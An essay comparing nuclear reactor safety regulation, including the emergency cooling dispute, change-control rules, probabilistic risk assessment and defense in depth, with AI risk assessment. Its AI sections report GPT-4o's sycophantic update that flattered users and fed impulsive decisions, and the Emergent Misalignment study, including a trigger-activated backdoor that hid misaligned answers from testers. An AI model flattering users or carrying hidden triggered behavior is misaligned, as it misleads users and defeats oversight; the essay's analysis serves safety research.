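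The main experiment was to be LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. They had planned to start the tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 officials did not expect them before late 1974. Poor management by the contractor, a change in the purpose of the tests and strict construction standards all caused delays. So did tight budgets, because the AEC was spending a growing share of its safety research money on a different type of reactor.

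In November and December 1970, the Idaho team ran four smaller tests using an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that engineers' methods for predicting cooling could be badly wrong even for a simple apparatus. They did not show that real systems would fail, because the apparatus had a single cooling loop and a commercial plant has two to four.

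In early 1971, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reported that the metal cladding around reactor fuel could become brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers had claimed that it would hold at temperatures up to 2,700°F. Brittle cladding can shatter, and the fuel may then collapse into a heap that water can't cool.

The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results from the public, and for a time even from its congressional oversight committee. After the story came out in May 1971, the agency issued interim rules in less than a month. Manufacturers had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing coolant, about a quarter to a third of the supply, would be lost. Even so, their calculations had to show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F. To comply, some plants would have to cut power, by an estimated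 2 percent at Indian Point II in New York and 7 or 8 percent at two Turkey Point reactors in Florida.

Walker judges that the AEC acted so fast mainly for political reasons, and the rules did not settle the dispute. Scientists at Oak Ridge doubted that the temperature limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. In December 1971, the licensing board for Indian Point II said it did not have enough information to grant a license. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC then held 135 days of public hearings over a year and a half, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule appeared in January 1974 and lowered the limit to 2,200°F.

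The LOFT reactor finally supplied data on various pipe breaks in the late 1970s and 1980s, according to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*. In a 1988 Federal Register notice, the NRC concluded that the required calculations were "highly conservative" and that real cladding temperatures would be much lower. It began to accept more realistic models from companies, as long as the companies accounted for the uncertainty in them. Newer research found further ways for cladding to become brittle, which led the agency to propose revised criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis*, from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that the tests on fuel that has spent longer in a reactor used a heating rate inherited from early experiments, so their results may not apply to every kind of pipe break.

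For several years, then, the United States licensed reactors without knowing whether a critical safety system would work. No large pipe broke in that time, so the public was not harmed, but this was partly luck. The safety margins had a sounder basis. Engineers disagreed about how hot the fuel would get, but they agreed that less water, more power and hotter cladding were always worse. They could therefore assume the worst for each and lower the power until the calculated result was acceptable.

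### What AI developers can predict

Developers can forecast a model's average performance very well. The error a model makes in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, data and weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used this regularity to predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The report also gives an example of something OpenAI could not predict. Models had been getting worse at one type of reasoning question as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

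Smooth average progress can produce sudden changes in particular abilities. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the abrupt jumps researchers had reported come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. If they are right, better measurements would make the jumps easier to foresee. But a regulator worried about a cyberattack, for example, cares whether the whole attack succeeds. To predict that, the regulator would have to know which steps the attack requires and how often the next model will get each one right.

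Newer trends have similar limits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster from 2024. Models released later in 2025 exceeded the seven-month trend. A forecaster could have foreseen that models would complete longer tasks, but not exactly when. The trend also does not show which tasks a new model will fail or what it will do when it fails.

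Regulators assumed the worst about emergency cooling, but that remedy is harder to apply to an AI model. They knew which conditions would make a reactor less safe, whereas the same change to a model can reduce some risks and increase others. A more capable model may follow its safety instructions more reliably and also do more damage when it ignores them. The nearest equivalent to running a reactor at lower power is restricting what a model can reach, for example by denying it internet access or limiting how many actions it can take. That may be a sensible precaution, but developers can't calculate how much access is safe in the way the AEC could calculate that a particular plant had to give up 2 percent of its power.

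### Drugs that nobody could explain

Drug regulation offers a strong counterargument, because regulators approve drugs without a full account of how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the British pharmacologist John Vane explained its main action only in 1971. Under American labeling rules, if no one knows how a drug works, the manufacturer states this on the label. The Food and Drug Administration does require evidence from controlled trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. On this view, a regulator could license an AI system in the same way, by testing what it does and leaving the explanation for later.

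A regulator can approve a drug without understanding how it works, but it relies instead on trials whose results should carry over to later use. Each pill contains the same compound in a known dose, and the company needs permission for any manufacturing change that could significantly affect the drug. The patients in the trial resemble those who will take it. The approval covers stated uses, although doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for others. And patients' bodies do not deliberately provoke harmful effects from the drug. A developer could meet most of these conditions for a narrow AI system, such as one that reads chest X-rays in hospitals similar to those where it was tested, but few of them for a general-purpose model that anyone can use for any request.

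Trials also miss some harms. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for about five years before a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the company withdrew it in 2004. With AI, a failure rate too low to show up in testing can still produce many failures, because models handle so many requests. If testers try 100,000 requests and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day.

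Statistics can extend a trial's results somewhat beyond the cases tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more requests. This let them forecast the highest probability among up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Reactor licensing had no equivalent in its early years, when researchers could not run many accidents and count the results. But the method covers only behavior that testers already know to look for, and it assumes that real users resemble the test sample and that the model behaves the same in testing as in use.

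### Keeping the approved machine

Reactors change over their lives as parts wear out, owners install new equipment and regulators order improvements. The small Humboldt Bay plant in California started up in 1962, and by 1976 it had received orders for 64 safety upgrades, 42 of them specific to its unusual design. A new plant can also differ from its paperwork. When fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit in October 1966, investigators took months to find that two pieces of zirconium had broken loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had added the metal as a safety measure but left it off the construction drawings.

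An NRC rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 governs the changes that a company may make on its own. The comparison starts from the plant's final safety analysis report, a document that describes the equipment, the procedures and the analyses showing that they will work, and which the company has to keep up to date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the company must get a license amendment before it makes a change that would do any of the following:

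- alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license;
- more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident already analyzed, or the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those analyzed;
- exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel cladding, the cooling system or the containment;
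- depart from the methods of analysis on which the safety case relied.

For anything else, the company records why no amendment is needed and reports its changes at least every two years. It must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, partly to give companies more flexibility, and the framework it finalized in March 2026 contains a similar test.

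This works because engineers can usually work out how a new valve will affect the accidents they have already analyzed. The same judgment is much harder for an AI model, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more flattering, and the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company adjusted the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began a rollback the next day that took about 24 hours.

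*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new training signal weakened the one that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which looked beneficial by itself, and thought that together they had probably caused the flattery. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

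If a version of 50.59 had applied, OpenAI would have had to ask whether the update could produce a new type of failure, and its tests would have given no reason to say yes. The testers' unease was the only warning. A rule requiring the company to write down why it dismissed that warning might have stopped the release, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would let this kind of concern block a launch. Change control could therefore help even where engineers can't predict the effects of a change, by making people pause, but it would not provide the assurance that the nuclear rule does.

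The rules for emergency cooling include a safeguard against several small changes adding up. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a company must report within 30 days if corrections to its computer model shift the predicted peak cladding temperature by more than 50°F in total. It must add the sizes of the shifts, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. A similar rule could have caught OpenAI's combination of changes if there were a single number for a model's behavior comparable to cladding temperature, but nobody has found one.

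A small amount of fine-tuning can also change far more than the behavior it targets, whereas an engineer who replaces a reactor valve does not have to wonder whether the containment will behave differently as a result. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of it writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The researchers could not fully explain the effect.

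Developers can also change what a system does by connecting the model to new tools, without altering its weights. Each new connection puts the model in situations where nobody has tested it.

One could object that somebody chose to make all these changes, and that a regulator could forbid them. AI has an advantage over reactors here, because a model's weights don't age, while neutrons gradually make the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle. An inspector could use a short digital fingerprint to confirm that every copy matches the approved file. OpenAI could also go back to the earlier GPT-4o within a day, which no one could do with a rebuilt reactor.

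But the approved behavior comes from the whole system, not just the weights. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude noticed that its answers had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the decline to three faults in the software and servers that ran the model. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16 percent of requests to one version of Claude in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's own tests had not detected the decline.

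A regulator could freeze the servers, the instructions and the tools along with the weights. Developers would then have to wait for approval to fix a security flaw that attackers were already using, unless the regulator exempted urgent repairs. Reactor owners face the same problem on a smaller scale, but they can usually show by analysis that a repair won't make anything else worse.

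## Failure modes that can be listed in advance

The rule on plant changes makes a company compare each modification with the accidents it has already analyzed, so the comparison misses any accident that nobody has analyzed. Regulators' first list of accidents was short. It consisted of design-basis accidents, which a plant must be built to withstand under the rules, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Engineers assumed that a plant able to survive these would also survive anything milder.

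General Electric, which built reactors, disputed this in the 1960s. According to ANS, it told the AEC that the accidents the agency had chosen left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The company had an interest in the argument, because it wanted to rely on backup cooling pumps and relax containment requirements, but it was right about small mishaps. PRA starts from a much longer list and assigns a frequency to each entry.

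### Building a risk assessment

Analysts collect initiating events from operating logs and studies of similar plants. They also reason backward from the outcome they fear. A core can overheat only if it produces too much heat or loses too much cooling, so they ask what could cause either, then what could cause that, and so on. Working backward does not guarantee a complete list, but it shows them where to look.

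For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree, which starts with the disturbance and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. In an example with made-up figures, a plant loses grid power 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. Two diesel generators can then run the cooling pumps, and each fails on 1 demand in 100. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power, and in 1 case in 10 they don't.

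| After the grid fails | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.04 × 0.9999 | about 0.04 | Core stays cool |
| Both fail, power returns in time | 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0000036 | Core stays cool |
| Both fail, power does not return in time | 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0000004 | Core damage |

Core damage follows 4 times in 10 million years if the generators fail independently. If a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both generators, the true rate could be much higher.

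Analysts get figures like the 1 in 100 from fault trees, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program. A fault tree starts with a failure and breaks it down into causes. A generator fails if it does not start, stops early, or is out of service for maintenance. If those causes have probabilities of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003, the analyst adds them to get 0.01, which is accurate enough for small numbers. The plant loses all generator power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. A real plant has thousands of components, and its fault trees go down to individual valves and relays.

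Every input is uncertain, so analysts give each one a range. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. If the generators in the example actually failed 3 times in 100, core damage would be nine times as frequent, because the calculation multiplies by their failure rate twice. In its 1990 study of five American plants, the NRC therefore reported core damage frequencies as probability distributions instead of single numbers.

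Analysts can also use the finished model to judge how serious a real fault was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* mentions doing this after the discovery of a broken emergency cooling pump. In the example, suppose inspectors find that one generator has been broken for some time. The frequency of core damage during that time was 4 per 100,000 years, 100 times the normal rate, although nothing had visibly gone wrong.

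The result also depends on the study's scope. EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear plants, covered every operating state in one reactor study, from full power to refueling, but limited that part of the analysis to internal events, which by convention exclude hazards such as earthquakes. A reader who compares two plants' totals without checking the scope may be comparing studies that cover different failures.

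### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC's earlier attempts to estimate how often reactor accidents would happen had gone badly. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with very little operating data estimated at most one major accident per 500 reactor-years. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion years. The AEC's staff judged both useless. General Electric later claimed that the probability that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance was below one in 400 trillion, while outside experts estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense."

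In March 1972, Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer whom the AEC had recruited to lead a much larger study. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, which cost several million dollars and became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

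Rasmussen's team drew event trees and fault trees for two plants and extended the results to a fleet of 100. It used reactor failure records where possible, then data from other industries, and engineers' judgment where neither existed. It estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty factor of five either way, or about one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

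The NRC announced the results confidently, describing nuclear plants in its press release as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Representative Morris Udall, whose committee oversaw the agency, had misgivings, especially about the summary. In response, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its uncertainty range was too narrow. They found Rasmussen's team too pessimistic in some places, for example in giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. They found it too optimistic elsewhere, and did not accept its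 claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

The reviewers were harshest about how the team had estimated the chance that a reactor's control rods would fail together, writing that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The team had calculated an upper bound and a lower bound a million times smaller, then taken their geometric mean, about one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been close to one in a million.

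Industry analysts disagreed with part of this. In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, they argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error range was too small by a factor of 13. The accident record since then is evidence against the first claim. If the rate of core-damage accidents at American plants were below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, there would have been at most about a 5 percent chance of such an accident in their 5,200 reactor-years so far, and one happened within months of the review.

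On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA, and let its staff use the study's numbers to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Hendrie (1979), the agency's chairman, sent the new policy to three congressional committees. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were.

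### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Steam forming in the cooling system pushed up the water-level reading that operators relied on, so they thought the system was overfull and cut back the emergency cooling. The leak continued for more than two hours until someone closed a backup valve.

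In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect the Reactor Safety Study's finding that routine disturbances, small leaks and human errors were important risks. All three later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

That does not show the study's list was complete. Rasmussen's team had analyzed a plant from a different manufacturer, and risk analysts at the time mostly considered operators' failures to act. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and deliberately reduced cooling that was working. The study had identified the right kind of accident but had not included that step.

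### What a list leaves out

The completeness problem can be written as a sum. If *L* is the total frequency of the accident sequences that analysts have listed and *U* is the total for those they have not, the true core damage frequency is

*R* = *L* + *U*.

A PRA estimates *L*. Its uncertainty range covers doubts about *L*, such as how often a generator fails, but not about *U*. More data on generators can narrow the range without bringing *L* any closer to *R*. When engineers say they are 95 percent confident in the result, they can only mean the listed part.

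Lewis and colleagues considered a complete list "conceptually impossible" in the mathematical sense. They asked instead whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions, and counted a contribution as significant if it at least doubled the overall risk. The reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could show this. Some pointed out that nobody had found an accident sequence of that size in the three years since the study, and that reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that overlooked accident types should have started to produce near misses. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

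A fault tree can omit failures that don't require a defective part. The reviewers cited the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940 because a moderate wind set its deck twisting. A fault tree that listed a failure rate for each beam and cable would not have included that collapse.

The same sum explains why the NRC could reject the study's total and keep using its method. If a company replaces a pump, the change in risk is the change in *L* plus the change in *U*. If the unlisted sequences have nothing to do with the pump, *U* stays the same, and the company can calculate the change in risk correctly even though nobody knows the total. This works only if engineers have good reason to think that the replacement doesn't affect the unlisted sequences.

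### The NRC's numerical guidelines

The NRC eventually adopted numerical safety goals, but did not make them license conditions. Under a 1986 policy statement, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. The second came to about 2 in a million.

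These goals are hard to use because they depend on the weather, the local population and the effects of radiation. In practice, the NRC compares plants against guidelines of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release, in which much of the radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. If American plants had exactly met the core damage guideline, the chance of at least one accident so far would have been about 40 percent, so the single accident on record isn't evidence that their risk is higher than the guideline.

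Guidance from 1998 applies these numbers to changes that companies propose. If a change would raise the core damage frequency by less than one in a million per year, the NRC will normally consider it. If the increase would be between one in a million and one in 100,000, the company must reasonably show that the plant's total stays below one in 10,000. The agency does not normally consider larger increases. In the illustrative plant, removing one diesel generator would add about 4 in 100,000, so the proposal would fail, and separate rules on backup equipment would also forbid it. The NRC's 1979 instructions to its staff followed the same logic, that an analyst can trust a calculated difference more than a calculated total.

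### Why regulators don't estimate the frequency of attacks

Rasmussen's team deliberately left sabotage out of its risk estimates, and Lewis and colleagues agreed, because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. A lack of data is only part of the difficulty. A generator that has failed once in 100 starts will probably fail at about the same rate next year, but an attacker chooses the time, studies the defenses, and looks for the combination of failures that does the most damage. In the illustrative plant, two generators fail together by chance once in 10,000 demands, but a saboteur who knows the plant would disable both.

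The NRC therefore sets a design-basis threat, a fixed description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives, are willing to die, and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs, on land or water, and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. A mock force attacks each plant at least every three years to test its guards.

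This replaces the question of how often attackers will come with the question of whether the plant would withstand a particular attack. The list of sequences is still useful because security staff need to know which combinations of equipment an attacker would have to destroy to cause core damage, and they can read these off the fault trees without using probabilities.

Deciding which attackers a nuclear plant must be able to withstand is partly political. In 2007 the NRC limited the threat that plants must defend against to what a private security force could reasonably be expected to handle. It left out deliberate crashes by large aircraft, which it considered the government's responsibility, but two years later it required designers of new reactors to analyze them. War was another gap, and Lewis and colleagues had noted in 1978 that plants in regions where conventional war was possible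 ought to have different designs and locations. In March 2022, Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, after fighting on the site.

A fixed threat would also suit AI misuse, where frequency estimates have the same weakness. A regulator could require a developer's safeguards to hold for a stated number of hours against attackers with stated skills and equipment. But a reactor's security team knows what it has to protect. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would have to specify each harmful result as well as the attacker, and the test would cover only those results.

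### Risk assessment adapted to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is the most direct attempt to transfer the method to AI. It keeps the central idea of PRA, in which assessors trace causal paths from a source of danger to a harm, estimate how likely and how severe each path is, and combine the results. It also requires assessors to record their assumptions, so that others can see what an estimate depends on. The group has turned the framework into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

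They give up the fault tree's breakdown into parts. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody knows how to divide a neural network into parts that each have a job and a failure rate. In place of components, assessors work through what the framework calls aspects of the system:

- its capabilities, such as planning or writing software;
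- its knowledge of particular fields, such as chemistry;
- its affordances, meaning what its surroundings let it do, such as sending email or spending money;
- the areas of society in which it could do harm.

People assessing the risks of an advanced AI system trace paths forward from its abilities to possible harms, and backward from harms to the abilities that would make them possible. They consider harm from incompetence as well as competence. Because there is no long failure record, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, instead of calculating precise figures.

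Wide bands are a reasonable way to handle missing data, and Lewis's group had recommended bounds where the data would not support a single number. They do not solve the completeness problem, though, because each band describes a path that an assessor thought of. The list of aspects makes assessors look in places they might have skipped, but it does not limit the possibilities as physics does for a reactor. A reactor analyst knows that every path to core damage must pass through too much heat or too little cooling, whereas no similar fact limits the ways in which a general-purpose system could cause harm.

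Wisakanto and colleagues explain the difference partly by comparing AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This overstates the problem for most current products, whose weights stay fixed while customers use them. Their stronger point is that a system can meet its goals in ways its designers never anticipated, which applies even to a model with fixed weights. Unlike a pump, an agent may try thousands of actions to finish a task, and one of them may be harmful.

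In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues are more cautious about how far the methods have come. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, and focused on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on some ways people could lose control of AI systems. They write that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can clearly specify and bound the ways a system fails, and that this "does not hold for frontier AI systems."

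Two proposals for assessing AI risk keep the Reactor Safety Study's practice of splitting a disaster into smaller events, estimating a probability for each, and combining them, but replace the failure records with other sources of estimates. In the first, experts write out scenarios step by step and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In a cyberattack, for example, the chance that an attacker steals data depends on whether the attacker has already broken in. Analysts can update the network when a new test shows that an AI model has become better at breaking in, but only for events that are already in the diagram.

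Jackson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to cover the range of risks, how to validate a model and who should build it. They also report no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for. They describe the PRA for AI framework as robust and defensible, but this is not an independent endorsement, because Wisakanto is an author of both papers.

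They are also too generous to the nuclear industry. Lewis's group had found that nobody could fully list a reactor's failures, either. The difference between reactors and AI is one of degree, and it comes from what engineers know about the unlisted part. Reactor engineers could argue that this part was probably small and that most changes to a plant would not affect it. A 2025 experiment gave a reason to doubt the second claim for AI.

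### A failure nobody had listed

Betley, Tan and colleagues came across emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behavior from narrow training to unrelated subjects, while testing whether models could describe habits learned in training. One model had learned to write insecure code, and its answers about itself were so strange that the researchers began asking it about other things.

None of the 6,000 training examples of insecure code contained any discussion of AI, politics or violence. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers. Incoherent answers did not count as misaligned. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected because they drew out the behavior, and about 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48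 questions fixed in advance.

Several comparisons narrowed down the cause. A model trained on 6,000 examples of secure code gave no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce them. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code also prevented the effect, which seemed to depend on the assistant in the examples deceiving someone who trusted it. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. With the marker present, it gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions. Without it, the rate was below one in 1,000, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have found the model almost normal.

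A company that assessed this fine-tuning the way a reactor owner assesses a new pump would have tested only for the risks of insecure code. In the sum, the fine-tuning changed *U* as well as *L*. If such changes are common, even the comparisons that the NRC still trusted in 1979 are unreliable for AI. They may not be common, since the experiment deliberately used training data that was bad throughout, and most commercial fine-tuning uses nothing like it. But nobody had a theory that could have predicted which narrow changes would affect a model's behavior more broadly.

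### Whether the list can grow from experience

The obvious reply is that reactor lists were incomplete as well, and that engineers extended them as plants ran. For example, operators at the Kahl reactor in Germany found that all the new relays in the emergency shutdown circuit were defective, because their plastic coating had not cured properly. A similar defect turned up at the Monticello plant in Minnesota in tests before it started running. NRC staff counted one such failure of the shutdown system in 659 reactor-years. If plants test their relays every month, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when a plant needs it is roughly

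(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.00006,

or 6 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues noted that this was four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. A failure missing from the original data had become an entry with a number.

This works only if someone notices the failure. At Kahl, a test revealed it. NRC licenses required utilities to test important safety systems periodically and to report failures of safety-related equipment, and the agency used what it learned when it reviewed other plants. AI failures can be harder to see, because a wrong answer may look as polished as a right one. For example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and the users who tried it before its release liked it. A record of every action an AI agent takes would help, but someone would still have to recognize the harmful ones.

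The warning also has to reach the people who can act on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as others would at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and an operator isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. The same manufacturer had supplied Three Mile Island's reactor, and one of its engineers warned in writing that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The operators at Three Mile Island received no new instructions before their accident. Afterward, utilities set up an organization to share lessons, and the NRC began screening plants' reports for precursors. This obstacle is not specific to AI, and a government could demand the same of frontier developers.

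Early failures also have to be survivable. Davis-Besse suffered no core damage, and Three Mile Island's containment held. Most AI failures so far have been much less serious than a reactor accident, and people can learn from them with little harm. But learning from early failures doesn't work when the first failure of its type is a disaster, as might be the case if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

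AI developers have one large advantage over reactor engineers in finding failure modes, because they can train a model to misbehave, study it and delete it. Reactor engineers could not melt hundreds of cores to study the results. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment without harming anyone. Other groups soon reproduced it using different models and other kinds of bad training data, such as harmful medical advice, and OpenAI reported that a small amount of further training on good examples could largely reverse it. Developers can now test for it after each round of fine-tuning. This failure mode joined the list within months, while the nuclear industry took years to learn the lesson of small leaks.

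Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rough method for estimating how much is left to find. It divides the number of failure types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of failures, which gives the approximate chance that the next failure will be of a new type. If a fleet has had 200 failures and 10 of them were one of a kind, that chance is about 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as the previous 200. It also ignores how harmful each failure was, so a low figure is little help in judging the risk of a rare catastrophe.

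That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of similar reactors that run for decades. It is doubtful for AI models, because developers replace them within months and each new model has new abilities. Some failure modes, such as emergent misalignment, do carry over from one model to the next. But nobody has measured what share of a model's failure modes recur in its successor, or how many new ones the successor adds, so a developer can't tell whether its list is getting closer to complete.

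## Safety layers that fail independently

Nobody can list every way a reactor might fail, so regulators also require protection that does not depend on such a list. A containment building can hold radioactive steam whether or not anyone foresaw the accident that released it. But extra layers help much less if whatever defeats one also defeats the next.

### From two barriers to five levels

The idea of defense in depth comes from military strategy, and the NRC links it to the trench warfare of the First World War. The AEC applied it to reactors in its 1957 study of a worst-case accident, known as WASH-740. The AEC argued that even the destruction of a core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached." These were the steel vessel around the core and the container around the reactor.

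The reactor vessel and the containment building protect less than two independent barriers would, because the same heat can damage both. A core without cooling can melt through the vessel and then threaten the building, which is why the 1967 task force doubted that containment would hold if emergency cooling failed. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out the general principle that barriers themselves need protection.

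Regulators therefore began to count safety functions as well as physical barriers. In 1967 Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, described three lines of defense to Congress: good design and construction, safety systems that stop mishaps from growing, and systems that limit how much radioactive material escapes. Drouin and colleagues found other versions with two to five layers. Some definitions don't make clear whether a second set of pumps is a separate layer or part of an existing one, and there is almost no guidance on how much defense in depth is enough.

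The IAEA's version has five levels, each of which should take over if the one before it fails:

1. Prevent failures, through cautious design and careful construction.
2. Control abnormal operation, for example by shutting the reactor down automatically.
3. Cool the fuel in a design-basis accident, using emergency systems.
4. Contain an accident that is worse than the design basis, and manage it to limit the damage.
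5. Protect people off the site if radioactive material escapes, for example by evacuating them.

These layers matter most for accidents that nobody has thought of. At Three Mile Island, the operators made a mistake that the Reactor Safety Study had not included, but the containment held. Drouin and colleagues describe two schools of thought about how many layers to require. Structuralists want several, whatever the calculations show. Rationalists want enough to make up for what the calculations leave out. The rationalist approach requires fewer layers, but it depends on judging how much the calculations leave out, which nobody can calculate.

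### When one cause stops both generators

The illustrative plant has two diesel generators, each of which fails on 1 demand in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. But two generators of the same model often share a fuel supplier, a maintenance crew and any design mistakes, so one cause can stop both, which is called a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. Beta is the fraction of each generator's failures that come from a cause that also stops the other. If *q* is the chance that one generator fails, the chance that both fail is

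β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

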